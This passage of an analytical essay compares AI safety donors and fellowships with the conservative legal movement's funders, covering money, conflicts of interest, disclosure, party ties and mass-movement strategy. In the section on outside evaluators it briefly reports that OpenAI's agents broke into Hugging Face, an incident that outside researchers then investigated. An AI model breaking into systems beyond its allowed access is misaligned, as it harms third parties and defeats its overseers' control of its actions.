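Forlini explains the attacks as an attempt by opponents of regulation to discredit fears about AI before Congress passes laws based on them. The administration also worried about falling behind China and about a slowdown hurting the stock market. The timing fits this explanation, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had given loud public warnings about AI a week before Forlini's article appeared, and Trump had quickly rejected an international slowdown. Officials may also dislike the movement itself.

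The attacks do not seem to have reduced public concern, which grew after the administration's campaign began. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, nevertheless conceded that the movement's name carried "a lot of baggage", while defending the movement's goals.

Officials who treat the donors as enemies of the AI industry also leave out how closely the two are connected. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published by Talking Points Memo, the liberal journalist Josh Marshall observes that effective altruists and members of related movements are everywhere among both the developers of AI and those warning about it. The Koch network had no real equivalent, because liberal regulators and the businesses they regulated did not mostly come from one social circle.

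### Crypto, oil and drug companies

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on political money, compared the AI companies with other industries instead. Its paper *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to super PACs and undisclosed political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. It argued that they were closely following the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on elections and lobbying to resist regulation, and named oil and drug companies as older examples.

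According to the Campaign Legal Center, the AI industry began with large gifts to Trump's inaugural committee after the 2024 election. When the administration made policies the companies liked, they turned to Congress. The center argued that this spending drowns out everyone else's concerns, and cited a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area.

This comparison is about industry money, but it partly involves AI safety funding because the $180 million includes gifts from Anthropic. The Campaign Legal Center counts those gifts together with money from OpenAI's president and the investors behind Leading the Future. Grouping them makes sense if the concern is that a few rich companies have too much access to politicians, but less sense if it is resistance to regulation, since Anthropic's largest known gifts went to Public First Action, which supports regulation.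 Some safety donors, too, had crypto's example in mind when they gave.

The Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure, tighter rules against coordination between outside groups and candidates, and eventually limits on election spending by companies and billionaires. Those limits would restrain both Public First Action and Leading the Future, but would hardly affect grants to RAND or salaries for Horizon fellows, the kind of influence that worried the critics in Politico's 2023 coverage.

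### How scholars describe the field

Few academics have made the comparison, partly because they have paid little attention to the giving itself. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott note in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that critics have widely attacked effective altruism's moral philosophy but seldom studied the movement as philanthropy.

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, is an exception. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she argued that the movement told the public about malaria nets and global poverty, while its core members cared more about AI and the distant future. In her account, outreach drew people in with poverty and moved some of them on to AI. She quoted William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, writing in 2012 that newcomers often started with poverty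 or animal suffering and then came to accept the arguments about existential risk.

Gleiberman followed the movement's websites and forums for four years and analysed 4,836 documents. Her evidence is much stronger than Nancy MacLean's evidence that James Buchanan gave libertarians a strategy of stealth, because Gleiberman could quote the movement's leaders discussing recruitment in public. But Gleiberman prioritised posts about outreach and communication, which probably made the movement look more preoccupied with recruitment than it was. MacAskill's remark could also describe ordinary persuasion, such as a church attracting people with a food bank and later talking to them about God, which is not necessarily deceptive.

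Her companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), goes further and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In her account, transhumanists had a reputation as cranks and became respectable by talking about safety. James Hughes, a transhumanist, had recommended roughly this in a 2002 strategy paper. She adds that the movement's main funders were technology billionaires with investments in AI and biotechnology.

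In the book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff tell part of the same history differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, began in 2000 to speed up the creation of very capable AI. It changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might do great harm. Campos and Schiff see a change of mind rather than the change of presentation that Gleiberman describes. Teles and Hollis-Brusky disagree in much the same way about why conservative lawyers gave up judicial restraint.

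Work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues comes closest to the scholarship on the Federalist Society. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Its members sustain it through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions, and they take its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Hollis-Brusky calls the Federalist Society a "political epistemic network", which means nearly the same thing but puts more emphasis on getting members into powerful positions.

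A network of this kind can have considerable influence with little publicity, and Muehlhauser has described the field's work in similar terms. In a forum post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the international network of AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and a draft European code of practice. He was correcting fellow effective altruists who overrated public argument, but a critic could quote the post as an admission that the field works largely out of public view.

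### Lessons from other movements

Campos and Schiff do not discuss the Koch network or the conservative legal movement. They think the AI safety field most resembles two other expert-led efforts, the open-source Internet community and the nuclear safety community. They would like the field to learn from movements with far more public support, including those for animal welfare, the environment and civil rights.

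They trace the difference to the field's founders, who treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem. That left ordinary people with little to do, since very few can do advanced computer science. Campaigners for animals and the climate presented their causes from the start as social problems, which anyone can help with by eating less meat or joining a march.

Their best example of what a campaigner can do with little money is the animal advocate Henry Spira. He threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with hostile advertisements and demonstrations, but also talked regularly with their employees. The threats gave him bargaining power, which he used in those conversations to win specific changes.

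A movement can also benefit from its radicals, because a company facing angry protesters may prefer to settle with moderates. Campos and Schiff call this the radical flank effect and acknowledge that researchers still dispute it, since radicals can also discredit a cause. When they wrote, the AI safety field had too few activists to try this strategy. The field now has more public sympathy, although much of the opposition that voters expressed in 2026 was to data centres.

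They also warn that a field with a handful of wealthy donors is exposed to whatever happens to those donors, as grantees discovered when Bankman-Fried's fortune vanished. Relying on many small donors would be safer, they argue, and those donors would also write to politicians and attend protests.

They found it harder to say how donors could learn what works. An environmental group can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented. Even the effect of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is still disputed. Critics within the field think it helped the company speed up AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety.

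Campos and Schiff also liken the field's friendships with AI companies to environmentalists being close friends with oil executives. They think these ties may discourage the field's organisations from funding work hostile to the companies. But the ties also helped produce the field's best-known public success, a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. The field failed to form an alliance with researchers on AI bias and privacy, who had more reason than the companies to want regulation. Many of those researchers thought that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, while some people in AI safety thought the catastrophic risks were much greater than those harms.

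## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

AI safety donors most resemble their conservative predecessors at the start, when a few rich people pay for scholars, courses and first jobs. The resemblance weakens later because conservatives had decades to work, a political party that wanted their help, and judges with life tenure, none of which AI safety donors have had so far.

### How few donors there are

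AI safety funding is concentrated, as funding was in both precedents, but it depends on fewer donors than either did. Olin was the largest funder of law and economics, but Scaife, Bradley and Smith Richardson also funded the conservative legal movement, and several hundred people joined the Koch seminars. AI safety has Coefficient Giving and a much smaller group of other donors. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly to AI safety.

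AI safety also has few grantmakers. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $600 million, each would direct an average of $10 million to $20 million a year.

The number of donors should now grow. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and many of its 5,300 employees will soon be able to make large gifts. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", as Pollard reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). But donors who all hold shares in one company are less independent of one another than ordinary donors are.

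### Donors with shares in AI companies

Charles Koch's company stood to gain from the lighter regulation and lower taxes that his network promoted. Many AI safety donors have, or will have, money that depends on Anthropic's share price, which can be interpreted in two ways.

The hostile reading is that the donors profit from fear. In September 2026 Bass (2026), a critic on social media, accused Anthropic of building a "regulatory capture machine", meaning a way for an industry to control the rules meant to restrain it. In his account, Good Ventures held Anthropic shares that rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argues that this money pays both for journalism that alarms the public and for evaluators such as METR, which would check the models under any new rules. His figures are unconfirmed. To support the accusation, he would also need an example of an evaluator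 softening a finding to protect the shares, which a rise in their value doesn't provide.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument, in which nobody has to act in bad faith. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year, or $500 million. If an AI disaster halves the share price, the foundation has only $250 million to give, just when outside scrutiny is most needed. Even ordinary trading can change these sums substantially. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the estimated value of the charitable commitments by Anthropic and its employees fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within days of the listing.

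On a friendly reading, the donors bought a say in a dangerous industry and are asking for things that would cost them money. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally. Moskovitz told the New York Times that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Jacobine 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He added that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which would probably make the shares worth less.

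The more favorable interpretation fits Moskovitz's public position better, but a conflict of interest remains because a nonprofit also has more to spend when the shares it holds rise in value. His spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check what it funds.

The analogy therefore holds only partly. Both sets of donors have a material interest, but Koch's usually matched his cause, while whether an AI shareholder's does depends on the rule. A licence that only large companies can afford might raise Anthropic's value, and a pause in development would almost certainly lower it. Muehlhauser warns that free-market methods may fail for ideas that enrich nobody powerful. AI safety now has wealthy backers, but they may be least dependable when asked to support the rules that would cost the companies most.

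Some people who worry about AI share the critics' unease. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something was going wrong.

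### People and ideas

The analogy holds best for training and placing people. Funders in both fields paid for courses and fellowships, found jobs for the graduates, and hoped that some of them would become influential. Jacobin objects that AI safety money mostly circulates within a "self-selecting community" of researchers and activists. The same is true of most field-building, including the Olin Foundation's, because few people apply for fellowships in subjects they don't take seriously.

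Jacobin's better argument is that nobody has a robust technical plan for making advanced AI safe, so a fellowship may produce little except applicants for more fellowships. Its argument that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion is weak. Investors buy Anthropic's shares because they expect its products to make money, and only part of the company's spending goes to safety.

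The donors also funded ideas before policies, as Hayek advised, but the analogy holds only in part. Writers on AI risk had been making their case for years before Congress took an interest. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, came out in 2014. However, law and economics gave judges a method they could apply to almost any case, while AI safety has given officials a warning and some tests, with much less agreement about what to do next. Bostrom's warning also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which became another company building the technology he feared.

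### Manne's judges and Horizon's fellows

Henry Manne's course for federal judges and the Horizon fellowship both used donors' money to bring expertise into government, and both drew complaints about hidden influence.

| | Manne's course | Horizon fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Sitting federal judges, appointed by presidents of both parties | People who know about AI or biotechnology, with or without policy experience |
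| How they get in | In order of application | Written questions, interviews, references and a paid work test |
| What they study | Mostly price theory, full-time for about two weeks | How government works, memo-writing, and debates about AI and biosecurity, part-time for ten weeks |
| What donors pay for | Teaching, travel and a stay at a resort | Training, then a salary while they work in an office |
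| What power they hold | They decide cases | They advise and draft for others, who decide |
| For how long | For life, unless they retire or resign | Until the placement ends, unless somebody hires them |

Manne's seminars taught a new way of thinking to people who already had power, whereas Horizon teaches people who already know the subject how to be useful to the powerful. Criticism of the two programmes differs too. The Intercept (2018) calls Manne's seminars indoctrination, which is too strong for a course that several liberal judges attended and enjoyed. Still, that complaint is about changing participants' minds, while Horizon's critics object to which people it brings in.

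An appeals judge has much more power than a fellow. A judge who took the course at 55 and served until 75 could use it in cases for 20 years, and would need only one colleague on a panel of three to agree. A fellow who drafts a requirement to test AI models has to persuade a supervisor and then a senator. The senator has to get it through committee and both houses of Congress, and the president has to sign it. If that happens, however, the fellow has helped write a law for the whole country, whereas judges mostly interpret laws that Congress can change.

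Manne's course also operated on a much larger scale than Horizon's fellowships. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had taken it. In 2023 three of the four senators leading the work on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow, which is impressive for a new programme but amounts to only three offices. No one had thought of offering a course like Manne's before, and in a recording on LAist he called it "the nerviest thing imaginable". Horizon, by contrast, joined an established system in which scientific societies had long sent fellows to Congress.

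For these reasons, we can't infer what Horizon achieves from Ash and colleagues' estimates of how judges' votes changed after Manne's course. Researchers could instead compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but went without, which must exist because most fellows receive several offers. They could look at the bills and hearing questions that later came from each group. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows probably choose the offices that are already most interested in AI.

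The public can trace some of the funding more easily in the judges' case. According to a review by The Lever, described in a ZNetwork article, George Mason University and the Federalist Society paid for 251 trips by more than 100 federal judges in 2021 and 2022, over 40 per cent of the travel-related payments judges reported. Journalists could count the trips because judges have to disclose them. Horizon names its fellows, but part of the money that pays them comes through donor-advised funds.

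The Federalist Society is a better precedent for Horizon than Manne's course. Its student members also had no power when they joined, and the return on the donors' money depended on what those students did 20 years later.

### What $97 million buys

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, received $55 million to start and announced another $42 million in 2021, for a total of $97 million. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics from 1985 to 1989, according to Muehlhauser's history for Open Philanthropy. That is a little over $9 million in 2017 dollars. A single AI policy centre has therefore received more than ten times as much as the entire law and economics movement is known to have received in those five years.

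The ratio is less striking by year, because the two totals cover different periods. CSET's money was for about seven years, or $14 million a year, while law and economics received about $1.8 million a year over five years, so the yearly ratio is about eight. Those five years also cover only part of the funding for law and economics. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* puts the Olin Foundation's spending on the field at more than $68 million from 1977 to 2002. That would be about $93 million in 2017 dollars if Olin had spent it all in 2002, and the true figure is higher because most of the money was spent earlier, when a dollar bought more. Olin therefore probably spent more on law and economics over its lifetime than CSET has received.

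Neither version of the sum measures influence. CSET had to hire a staff in Washington. Olin paid for programmes at universities that already employed the professors, owned the buildings and attracted the students, so a small grant could redirect much larger sums. Olin's early grants also went to a field with plenty left to write about, while CSET was competing with established think tanks and, increasingly, the AI companies' own experts.

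The money's effects are hard to identify even long afterwards. A later Olin programme supported conservatives and moderates for a year or two while they prepared to become law professors. *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (2010) quotes Teles's view that the programme's impact was "very difficult to disentangle" from a changing legal culture and from law schools' greater willingness to consider conservatives. CSET's impact is similarly hard to isolate, because Washington's interest in AI would have grown after ChatGPT even without it.

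The sum shows that AI safety donors have not lacked money by the standards of the 1980s. If they achieve less than the Olin Foundation did, a shortage of funds will not be a good explanation.

### Time

The analogy mostly fails on timing. The students who held the Yale conference in 1982 waited 26 years for the Supreme Court to recognise an individual right to own guns. On that schedule, Horizon's first fellows, who started in 2022, would see their main victory in 2048. Nonprofit Quarterly describes Olin building up a group of conservative lawyers who would later become judges. A donor can do that only if there is enough time, and many AI safety donors think there isn't.

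Even the new money will arrive slowly. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to hold some of theirs until that November. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Canelakes found that the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that there are too few grantmakers and that much of the new money might therefore take years to spend while AI advances quickly. 80,000 Hours, a career adviser whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, but the shortage it describes is consistent with Hazell's count.

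Some of what conservatives did worked faster. If Ash and colleagues are right, judges voted against regulators more often within six years of attending a two-week course. Free-market economists also had their proposals ready when stagflation made politicians want them. A serious AI accident could create a similar opening, and well-drafted bills that donors had already funded would then be useful. Donors can copy this strategy quickly, but it depends on a crisis small enough to recover from.

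### A lasting point of control

AI safety has no equivalent of the federal judiciary, where a conservative judge can serve for 30 years even if conservatives lose several elections in that time. President Biden's reporting requirement for large AI models, which RAND staff helped write, lasted about 15 months.

One possible equivalent is the power inside an AI company to stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release at Anthropic, and asks whether that authority would last if the company missed a revenue target. This is the right test, because a judge who makes an expensive ruling keeps the job and the salary, while a company official who delays a profitable product is much less certain to keep theirs.

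Outside evaluators are another candidate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a researcher from Redwood Research and two from METR spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. But OpenAI had invited them, and evaluators who need an invitation have to worry about being invited back, however honest their current report is.

Permanence also has drawbacks. Judges whom the donors' allies helped select later ruled against a president many of those donors supported. In AI, a permanent rule could go out of date. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a political movement built around a training threshold of 10^25 operations (a measure of the computing used to make a model) would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. AI safety donors might do better with an agency that can revise its rules, although the industry would then have more chances to weaken them.

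### Party and disclosure

The analogy also fails here, at least for now, because the conservative legal movement could count on Republican senators and AI safety has no such bloc. The Trump administration treats effective altruism as an enemy, and many Democrats also distrust the movement, even though Moskovitz is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors. A former Biden official quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* said that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

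AI safety has sometimes benefited from not being tied to a party. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, after opposition from the populist right as well as from Democrats. A cause identified with the Democrats would have struggled to get that vote from a Republican Senate. The November 2026 elections have made the Democrats more important to AI safety, since most of the winning candidates its super PACs supported were Democrats. If that continues, donors may get more reliable votes but lose them whenever the party loses elections.

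The analogy holds fairly well for disclosure of political money and less well for research grants. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, so its critics can add them up, whereas Freedom Partners did not have to name the Koch network's donors. The investor Marc Andreessen has complained of "unaccountable dark money" behind warnings about AI. That description fits Public First Action, which can keep its donors' names private, much better than a published grant to CSET.

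Disclosure will probably get worse as Anthropic's employees give more. Pollard reports that Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds for them, so the public will know less about who pays for AI safety than it did when most of the money came from one foundation with a website. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic promises not to use the shares in its new charitable fund, which amount to 5 per cent of the company, for lobbying or political giving. The promise does not cover the rest of the company's money, and Anthropic had already given $40 million to Public First Action.

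### Ngo on power and resistance

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community provokes resistance because it is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who share its fears when hiring and awarding grants.

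He accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power, but thought this community went further than most advocacy groups. Its members judge actions by their results, and power is useful for almost any result. They also feel that time is short and that nobody else will act, and they have concentrated on a small elite.

Ngo's second claim was that societies defend themselves against such groups. Outsiders can't see motives, and people who want power for its own sake also say they want it for everyone's good. So outsiders look at who would end up in control, and often resist even when the argument for a policy is sound. He saw this in the attacks on billionaire funding, in conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and in the movement for freely available AI models. He expected the conflicts to get harder as more people, some of them very good at winning, realised that control of AI was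 worth fighting over.

He suggested putting more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they already feared AI, since competent officials would come to see the danger as the evidence grew. In a later addition, he advised people to stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that view leads them to try to control everyone else.

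Almost everything on Ngo's list also describes the conservative donors, who raised money, recruited students and hired people who agreed with them. They provoked resistance, including the Democracy Alliance, the American Constitution Society and many hostile books, but it did not stop them from winning a majority on the Supreme Court. So the precedent supports Ngo's claim that seeking power produces opponents, but not that the opponents will win. Conservatives could succeed despite being disliked because they had a party and judges with life tenure. AI safety donors have neither, so resistance should hurt them more.

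Ngo's explanation also leaves out opponents whose motive is financial. The investors behind Leading the Future would probably have fought strict rules whoever proposed them. A later reviewer, writing under Ngo's essay, had come to think his advice was of little use because almost any issue that becomes prominent in American politics now divides the parties, however cooperative its advocates are. The administration's attacks on effective altruism are consistent with both this objection and Ngo's theory.

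### Should AI safety build a mass movement?

Neither precedent began with a large membership. The Koch network hired organisers and recruited volunteers, and the conservative legal movement could rely on gun owners and opponents of abortion, who had their own organisations. Many people sympathise with AI safety, but few will turn up to support it. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 to demand an end to the AI race.

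Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks trying to create a mass movement would do more harm than good. He made his case in 2025, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book meant to alarm the general public. He argues that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. He argues that a movement also needs visible progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction go down.

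Leicht therefore expects that other causes would soon take over any movement large enough to matter, because most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, electricity or big companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

His most persuasive argument is about authenticity. He thinks the Senate voted against the ban on state laws because senators believed the public's opposition was genuine. If donors pay to organise such opposition, officials can dismiss it as astroturfing, or fake grassroots support, and may then dismiss genuine opposition too. Careful researchers with the same funders would also be blamed for what the protesters did. The accusation that effective altruists are behind Humans First, a group recruiting opponents of AI on both left and right, suggests he was right to worry.

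Alex McCoy, who organises the left for Humans First, told Transformer that this attitude was "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will pass something about AI and that whoever has organised voters will shape it. Experts can't match the industry's money, so they need allies who care about surveillance, children or work. McCoy thinks those concerns share a cause, which is that a few executives have too much power and nobody to stop them. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so it may reach Congress only alongside other causes.

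Supporters of a mass movement can also cite Scott Wiener's vetoed California bill, which several AI companies fought even though it was the kind of moderate proposal experts favour. But a narrower version later became law without a mass movement behind it.

Both sides can cite the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that organised politics would give angry people something better to do. Leicht could reply that headlines still linked the attack to AI safety, the guilt by association he had predicted.

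The elections of November 2026 helped McCoy's case more than Leicht's. Politicians noticed the local votes against data centres, although AI safety donors had not created the anger behind them. But most of the voters were not thinking about extinction, as Leicht had predicted. A popular movement against AI now seems to exist with or without the donors, who can choose whether to join it.

Leicht's proposal is closer to McCoy's than their disagreement suggests. He would support separate groups for people with a particular stake, such as artists or workers, and he praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-made images of child abuse. They still disagree about whether AI safety donors should be seen funding such groups. The Sierra Club has hundreds of thousands of members, so it would be hard to call it a front for a billionaire. A group funded by its members' dues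 would largely address Leicht's worry about astroturfing, but donors can't buy one ready-made.
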